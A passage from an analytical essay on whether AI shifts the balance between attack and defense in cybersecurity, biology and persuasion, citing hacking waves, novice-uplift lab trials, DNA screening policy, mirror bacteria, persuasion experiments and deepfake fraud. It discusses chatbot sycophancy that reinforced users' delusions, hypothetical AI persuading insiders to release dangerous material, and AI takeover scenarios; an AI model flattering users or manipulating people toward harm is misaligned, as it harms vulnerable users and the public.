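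Many attackers did not need an unpatched flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes attacks that relied on default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026).

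This finding supports both sides. Supporters of the aggregate measure can say that civilization already has the defenses it needs, since well-run organizations mostly kept these attackers out. Supporters of the weakest-link measure can reply that many organizations still had not applied remedies that had been available for years. Project Glasswing could not have helped much here either, because fixing a program's code does not change a customer's password.

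Large organizations also have poor practices, and even a wealthy institution can have a neglected system somewhere on its network. Martin notes that one of the automated tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack took some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days.

In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. However, the count includes breaches of every size, and part of the rise could come from better detection or from several firms reporting the same break-in at a supplier.

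On December 5, the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). Most attempts in such a campaign may fail, so the warning is better evidence of attackers' interest than of damage.

Serious incidents were a small share of the attacks reported to the NCSC in the year to the end of August, before most of the wave. It received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and judged 80 of those nationally significant. Attackers' tools may improve soon. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so Haigh expects some to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

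### One component in many systems

Horne cites a recent group of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The NCSC sent British organizations 110,000 notices and alerts about them. The makers of PHP could repair the language once, but owners then had to address the flaws on their own machines.

Cryptography, which keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them, is an even more widely shared component. A bank and a water utility may use the same algorithms. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or describe the methods.

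The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed there was no immediate threat, and confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's summary of a Financial Times report.

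The case is partly encouraging by the aggregate measure, because developers found the weaknesses and told the US government before announcing them, and a replacement already exists. An attacker who had found the weaknesses first might have used them secretly.

But organizations will not all replace their cryptography at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch in the first half of 2027. An old controller may never receive new cryptography, or may lack the computing power to run it. If criminals discovered a practical attack on a widely used algorithm, the skill needed to break into the bank and the utility would fall on the same day, but it would rise again much sooner at the bank.

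### Whether breaches add up to a catastrophe

In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff restored it within about six hours by going to substations and closing the switches by hand, but the companies needed months to repair their control systems. An attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

Manual control was decisive in Ukraine, but it is not always available. In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline to stop the intrusion from spreading and restarted it after five days. Some filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

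Hospitals have taken longer to recover. Later that month, Ireland's health service switched off its computers nationwide after a ransomware attack, and hospitals canceled appointments and went back to paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but full recovery took about four months. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which analyzes blood samples for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

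Two attacks in 2017 spread much further because they used widely shared software. WannaCry reached computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours after finding what was effectively an off switch in the program. NotPetya began with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, spread to companies around the world, and caused about $10 billion in damage by the US government's estimate.

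The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's victims, reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It had lost almost every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that one copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Different rules from Hirshleifer's set can apply at different stages of the same attack, because the program needed only one careless supplier to get in and Maersk needed only one surviving copy to rebuild.

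None of these attacks came close to a global catastrophe. The victims were weakly defended in some respect, and several were very important, but they recovered before the damage could grow. So far, neither a regional grid nor a fuel pipeline has met the standard for a critical target.

Many water systems failing at once could be a different problem from isolated failures. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. To keep 1% of them out of service, with each outage lasting five days, an attacker would have to disable another 100 every day. If each outage lasted 100 days, five a day would be enough. AI can increase the number of attempts, but the length of the outages depends on spare parts, backups and whether staff can run the plant by hand.

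Repair times could also lengthen as the number of victims rises. Ireland's health service and Colonial Pipeline could call on outside specialists because most other organizations were working normally. Five hundred utilities hit at once would compete for the same contractors and equipment. Infrastructure systems also depend on each other, since hospitals need water and water pumps need electricity. Defenses that seem independent in a single failure may not be when hundreds of organizations are hit.

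The historical record is also biased because most past attackers had reasons to stop. Most ransomware gangs want their victims to recover and pay, and the gang that gave Ireland the decryption key had little to gain from a collapsing hospital system. NotPetya's makers, who intended destruction, were an exception. An attacker with nothing to lose, whether a person or an AI, would not have those reasons to stop, so past attacks provide little evidence of how much damage such an attacker could do across many weak targets at once.

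## Biology

Like NotPetya, a pathogen spreads without further help from whoever released it, because it copies itself in each person it infects. Defenders have to make protection, deliver it and persuade people to accept it, often one person at a time. This is why biology is the usual example of a weak link.

Biology is the area where a target comes closest to being both critical and poorly defended, because an outbreak can begin with any unprotected person. It can kill hundreds of millions of people even if it falls far short of causing extinction.

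### Amodei on attack and defense

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this asymmetry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that biological agents spread quickly on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organizing very large numbers of people in a short time. Much of the damage happens before the response unless the response is extremely fast, which he thinks is rare. He has some hope that defense could keep up with attack in computer security if people invest in it. He has less hope for biology, where he would rely mainly on preventing attacks until better technology shifts the balance.

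Amodei worries that AI could change who is able to attempt a biological attack. Someone who can make a biological weapon today is probably highly trained, with a career and a lot to lose, so the ability and the wish to kill rarely occur in the same person. An AI that guided an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months would remove this negative correlation. The earlier calculation treated *p*, the share of people who are willing, and *n*, the number who have the means, as independent. If Amodei is right, that calculation overstates today's risk, and AI would raise the risk both by increasing *n* and by removing the correlation.

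The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could attack may not want to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and would take months of patience that most violent people lack. But he calls this flimsy protection, since motives change and some terrorist groups have been very patient.

The historical record fits either view. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that nobody has yet carried one out with AI's help. Amodei thinks past attackers, even skilled ones, did not use contagious weapons because they lacked the ability. But attacks could also be rare because few people are interested in carrying them out, and AI would do much less to change that.

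### How many people need protection

The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or protected. An outbreak grows if the same average, measured with protection in place, is above 1, and dies out if it stays below 1.

In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin estimated that defenses already under development could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. Cleaner air might reduce it fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay at home, might reduce it threefold, and a general strengthening of the immune system 1.5-fold:

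4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A reproduction number of 15 would then fall to about 0.8, and the disease would die out. Buterin concludes that no existing airborne disease could keep spreading.

His three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. If cleaner air only halved transmission, the product would be 9, and the same disease would have a reproduction number of about 1.7, so it would keep spreading.

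The calculation also assumes that everyone has all three measures. Let *R*₀ be the reproduction number without protection, *f* the factor by which the measures cut a protected person's chance of infection, and *c* the share of people who have them. If people mix evenly, the reproduction number becomes

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/*f*)

and the outbreak dies out when

*c* > (1 − 1/*R*₀) / (1 − 1/*f*)

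The result is the same if some of the measures stop people from passing the disease on instead of catching it, as long as the combined reduction is still *f*. With *f* at 18, the formulas give these values:

| *R*₀ | Share of people who need protection | *R* if 90% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 88% | 0.9 |
| 15 | 99% | 2.25 |
| 20 | Even 100% is not enough | 3 |

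For a disease with a reproduction number of 3, almost three people in ten can go without protection because other people's protection shields them. This resembles Hirshleifer's sum rule. With a reproduction number of 15, leaving little more than 1% of people unprotected is enough to keep the outbreak going, which is close to the minimum rule. Defense against disease therefore falls between the two rules, and is closer to the minimum rule for diseases that spread faster.

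Partial protection is useful even against a very contagious disease. With 90% of people protected, a reproduction number of 15 falls to 2.25, so one initial case leads to about 58 new cases in the fifth round of infection instead of about 760,000. The outbreak continues, but defenders have much more time to respond.

People do not mix evenly, however. If the unprotected people live mostly in one region, the disease will spread there almost as if nobody had protection, whatever the worldwide average. A country where everyone is protected is better off than a careful islander on Anarchia, whose high dike is useless if a neighbor's is low. An outbreak started by an infected traveler would die out in that country, because protection keeps the reproduction number below 1 there, even for a disease whose number would otherwise be 15.

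### Answering questions about virology

Researchers can measure uplift in biology most easily with written questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit research group, built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about problems in laboratory experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is counted as correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took, while the latest models in early 2026 scored between 55% and 61%.

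A model's high score does not show that a novice can use the model effectively. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested whether novices can do so in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading AI models.

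Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4.2, which raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without it and 22% for experts. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had been hard to overcome.

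Open-weight models now do well on these tests too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared its new model, Beam, with 12 other open models. On the 107 text-only questions in a newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52% and the best model 56%, while experts scored 21%. All 13 models also beat the experts' reference score on a second test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens.

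These tests cover practical knowledge, including how to work out why an experiment failed. But someone who answers the questions correctly may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish.

### A randomized trial in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of laboratory work itself, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease.

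The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The two studies of novices give very different impressions:

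| Test | Novices with AI | Novices without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 5% |
| Test on human pathogens | 41% | 10% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 69% | 55% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. After combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

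Nine successes in total are too few to rule out a useful effect. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site interprets the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems right for the models of that summer.

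How well the result applies to later models is less clear, because it depends on why the participants failed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. But SecureBio and RAND researchers who studied the participants' transcripts found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. More accurate models would correct bad advice more easily than they would make up for a lack of manual skill.

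The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attacker would have to do. AI might help more or less with those steps than with the tasks tested.

### Tests that point the other way

AISI has reported larger effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that current models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone. AISI checked this in a real laboratory, and its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

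These findings are compatible with Active Site's. A person may write sound instructions and then fail to carry them out, and some novices who succeed with a model might also have succeeded without one. Still, AISI's results make it hard to conclude that AI helps only with work outside the laboratory.

Developers have been cautious in response to such evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that the company added protections for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help is a weaker finding than proving that the models provide it.

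Trained biologists may gain more than novices, since they already have the manual skills and can recognize bad advice. In 2026, Anthropic ran a planning exercise with 33 biologists to test Claude Mythos Preview. Those with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. The exercise again tested only planning, and the Active Site trial included no experts.

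Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defense or add materially to the threats from comparable open models. The second criterion uses other open models as the baseline. If each developer compares its model with the last one released, small increases could add up to a large one without any single release counting as material.

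Developers of the most capable closed models can also control who uses them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and monitor account activity.

The formula with *p* and *n* gives a rough idea of what these effects would mean. If one person in a million is willing, increasing the number of people with the means from 10,000 to 14,000, a factor of 1.4, raises the chance that someone has both the will and the means only from about 1% to about 1.4%. For the danger Amodei describes, AI would have to give the means to hundreds of thousands of people or more, and Active Site's trial provides no evidence that the models of 2025 came close to that.

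### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker with a good plan still needs physical material. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check what is being ordered and who is ordering it. These checks happen downstream of the AI model, where Narayanan and Kapoor would like most defenses to be.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA follows a weakest-link rule, because a buyer seeking dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, makes this argument in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many suppliers voluntarily follow a common screening procedure, but one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from those that don't. Gammack therefore wants Congress to make screening compulsory, much as Varian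 recommends a legal standard of care for weakest-link systems.

Companies also differ in how well they screen. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. Most screening systems look for matches with known pathogens and toxins, so they are most reliable against threats that biologists have already studied. Gammack expects AI-designed sequences to make this limitation increasingly serious.

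US rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a 2023 executive order that made screening a condition of federal funding. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness office, records the requirements that followed in April 2024 and a May 2025 order for agencies to revise or replace them.

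The replacement came on November 5, 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the requirement over 340 days. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*, collects the reactions of biosecurity experts, who mostly call the policy real progress but see several gaps:

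- The policy does not bind researchers who have no federal funding.
- It applies only in the United States.
- It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy those back or exchange them, but does not require it.
- The government agency that has to make the system work, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, may not get enough money to do so.

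Congress could pass a law extending DNA screening to researchers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the text for such a law already exists. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would require suppliers to screen every order and customer, whoever pays for the research.

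American law cannot bind suppliers that operate and sell entirely abroad, but it might still influence them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American screening efforts with similar ones in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that screening could become common worldwide without a treaty if foreign companies have to screen to sell to American customers. This would work less well on suppliers that don't want American business, so they may be the weakest link.

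In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognized a dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would catch it, and more than a quarter would still miss it.

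Sentinel Bio's answer to this is to hide from would-be attackers which suppliers are careless. Someone who has to guess takes a 72% risk of an alert each time, which may be enough to deter anyone with something to lose, provided that suppliers report suspicious orders instead of only refusing them. Secrecy helps the defender here, whereas in the models by Bier and colleagues, making defenses visible helps. The two ideas are compatible if everyone knows that most suppliers screen but only officials know which ones don't.

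Even perfect screening would cover only one way to make a dangerous pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that there are others, and that vaccines and hospital preparations deserve more money, since they would also help against natural outbreaks.

### Defenses that work on an unknown pathogen

If prevention fails, the outbreak has to be detected. Most routine wastewater testing checks for a list of known pathogens. Metagenomic monitoring reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also find a pathogen that nobody expected, but only once enough people are infected to leave traces in the samples. Suppose detection requires 1,000 new cases per round of infection, and each round takes five days. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 would reach that point in about a month, and after another month of unchecked spread it would cause a million new cases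 per round.

Vaccines have arrived much more slowly than that. Researchers designed the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but Britain did not authorize one until December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, aims to cut the time to 100 days. Even 100 days would be too long to stop the outbreak in the example unless something else slowed it first.

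Protective equipment could protect people even if no one knows what the pathogen is, because a well-fitting respirator filters out particles regardless of what they contain. The equipment matters most for people who keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running, since their absence could turn an outbreak into a wider collapse. But governments have to buy it in advance. In early 2020, hospitals in some of the world's richest countries ran short of masks within weeks.

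Ventilation, air filters and far-UVC light also work on any airborne pathogen. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that kills microbes in the air but barely penetrates human skin, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that far-UVC lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. But few buildings have these lamps, and researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the small amounts of ozone they produce.

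Clean air avoids part of the asymmetry that Amodei describes. It protects everyone in a building that has the equipment, including people who would refuse a vaccine, and nobody has to organize a response once the equipment is installed.

Unprotected places limit what it can achieve. Suppose a third of infections happen in homes with ordinary air, and clean air elsewhere cuts the other two thirds tenfold. Total transmission falls to

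1/3 + (2/3)/10 = 0.4

of its original level, a cut of 2.5 times instead of ten. Perfect air everywhere else could not bring the cut above three times while homes stayed the same.

Cutting transmission 2.5-fold with clean air would lower a reproduction number of 3 to 1.2, so the disease would still spread. But over the 100 days it takes to produce a vaccine, new cases would grow from 1,000 to about 38,000 per round of infection, whereas without the cut the disease would infect much of the population. No single defense here would stop the outbreak, but clean air would give the vaccine time to arrive. This is good evidence for the aggregate measure in biology, although only for places that have installed the equipment before the outbreak starts.

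Amodei would count AI among the tools for improving these defenses, and governments have started to fund such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work includes vaccines, medicines and preventing the misuse of AI. The article also cites RAND, which warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon and recommends combining screening, detection, response and limits on access.

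### Mirror life

Layers of defense help less if one cause can defeat several of them at once. Mirror life, which does not yet exist, is a clear example. Many molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed versions, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognize and destroy invaders largely through molecules that fit together, and mirror molecules might not fit. The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria from many antibiotics and from the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They might then infect people, animals and plants and spread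 through the environment.

People usually count immunity, antibiotics and natural predators as separate defenses. Against mirror bacteria they would share a weakness, so together they might protect little better than a single defense. Air filters and respirators would still catch the bacteria, and a few drugs might still work, but respirators can't protect crops and wild animals.

The danger from mirror bacteria is very uncertain. The technical report behind the warning judged that someone could plausibly create them within one to a few decades. The bacteria might struggle to use ordinary food molecules, although Adamala and colleagues thought they could find enough nutrients to grow. Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could speed up their creation. Buterin says his argument about pandemics does not cover mirror life. He doubts mirror life would give an AI the sudden, complete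 victory that *AI 2027* describes, and thinks it is easier to see how people could defend themselves. He does not explain how, and a slow catastrophe could still be permanent if people could not remove the organism from soil and oceans.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders not fund such work, unless new evidence shows that it would be safe. Adamala stopped working toward a mirror cell. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee made a nonbinding recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who builds mirror-image molecules, has argued that a living mirror cell is still far out of reach and that restrictions should not block research on the molecules themselves, which could lead to longer-lasting medicines.

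The two positions are compatible, because a moratorium on whole mirror organisms would still allow most of that research. It would also be easier to maintain than a ban on ordinary dangerous pathogens. Building a mirror cell would take years and require custom-made molecules that few laboratories can produce, so for now only a small number of specialists could attempt it.

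## Persuasion

An attacker who lacks the skills or materials to cause a catastrophe can try to persuade someone who has them. Possible targets include payment clerks, power company engineers, heads of government and the few specialists able to attempt to build a mirror cell.

An attacker who wants to swing an election, or get a population to ignore a health warning, has to persuade many people. Persuading one gullible voter isn't enough, so the public's resistance adds up much as in Hirshleifer's sum rule. The minimum rule applies where one employee can open a door or approve a transfer, because the organization's safety then depends on its most easily persuaded employee.

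Isolated or mentally unwell people fit neither rule well. A chatbot that reinforces someone's delusions can seriously harm that person, and the total harm grows with the number of such users, but few of them could start a catastrophe.

### Moving the public

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, using one of eight strategies.

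Models that relied on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The researchers also had a second model choose the reply it predicted would persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't prevent propaganda campaigns by refusing to let its best model run them.

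The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other strategies. The researchers estimated that a model tuned for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by about 16 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

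Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found similar results with voters in real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), they had models argue for a leading candidate before votes in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who had favored the other side by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a hidden campaign might work better or worse.

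AI now also persuades better than skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

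AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

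Most of the effect on attitudes wears off within months:

| What AI changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Views on UK policies (2025 study) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Preferences between candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Views on UK policies (2026 study) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Donations to a charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |

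Suppose a candidate trails by 100,000 votes out of 10 million and so needs just over 50,000 voters to switch sides. If one conversation in 50 changes a vote, the campaign needs about 2.5 million conversations shortly before the election. If it holds them months earlier and only 14% of the changes last, it needs almost 18 million, more than one for every voter. An AI could easily produce that much text, but the campaign would have to get people to read it, whereas participants in these studies were paid for their attention. The other side can also run chatbots.

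A campaign that reaches people repeatedly might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this yet. Still, the public is the target that best fits the aggregate measure.

### From an opinion to an act

None of these results shows that AI could get an engineer to sabotage a power station. An engineer who did so would risk their job, their freedom and perhaps the lives of people they know, whereas changing a rating carries no risk.

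*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behavior by testing whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. The facts-and-evidence strategy, among the best for changing attitudes, got the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A test that measures only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can get people to do.

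The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If the same holds inside organizations, an AI may be better at getting a resentful employee to act than at turning a loyal one. It could search for resentful employees by talking to everyone.

In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. Giving was again a small, respectable act, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave higher-stakes decisions to future research.

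Averages are also the wrong statistic for judging the risk from insiders. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten changed their mind completely. The difference matters little to a campaign that needs many small changes, but an attacker looking for one insider cares only about the most persuadable person. There is some evidence of large individual changes. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

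The experiments could overstate the danger because they used harmless requests, or understate it because they allowed only one short conversation with a stranger. A real recruiter could spend months building a friendship, offer money or make threats. The fact that attitude changes fade is also less reassuring here, because an insider only has to stay persuaded until they act.

The number of people with access matters as much as how persuadable each one is. Suppose 1,000 employees can each release a dangerous material, and an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading each of them. If it approaches them all and the results are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is about 63%, by the same formula as for repeated attacks. If it instead approaches them one at a time, one in ten of those who refuse reports it, and the first report ends the campaign, its chance of success falls to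 about 1%. Reports let the employees' resistance combine, just as warnings let utilities combine their defenses. An AI that contacts all 1,000 in the same hour could avoid much of the effect of reporting.

Requiring two people to approve the release helps even without a report. If the employees work in 500 fixed pairs and the AI has to persuade both members of a pair, its chance of success is about 0.05%. This assumes that persuading one member does not make the other easier to persuade, which may be wrong if the AI tells both the same convincing lie.

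### Fake executives and officials

An attacker often doesn't need to change anyone's loyalties, because a loyal employee will do a great deal for someone they believe is the boss. In early 2024, criminals tricked an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup into sending them about $25 million. The employee had suspected that the first message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, was a fraud. The criminals removed those doubts with a video call in which they faked the officer and several colleagues.

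This is a clear case of the minimum rule, because the good judgment of Arup's thousands of other employees did not protect the money. The fake colleagues also removed a safeguard, since a nervous employee would normally look to others on the call for reassurance.

Impostors have also posed as powerful politicians. In June 2025, someone used AI to copy the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Officials described the attempt as unsophisticated and said it had failed.

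Simple checks can defeat a good voice imitation. In July 2024, an executive at Ferrari received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Calling back on a known number is a similar check. These checks do not require anyone to tell a real voice from a fake one, so they should keep working as the fakes improve, but only if every employee who can make a large payment uses them.

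People usually commit such fraud for money, and Arup survived its loss. The cases show that AI can help an attacker get past one person's judgment, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens, where procedures usually require more than one person and an unusual request attracts more suspicion.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

Over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, some people have come to believe that they have made a great scientific discovery, that the chatbot is conscious, or that someone is persecuting them. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognized diagnosis. One suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

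In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These numbers are large, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused the emergencies. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, more than four times the 0.07% that OpenAI found. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have many users in crisis even if it had no effect on them. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own methods for detecting rare conversations, which may miss people who hide their symptoms.

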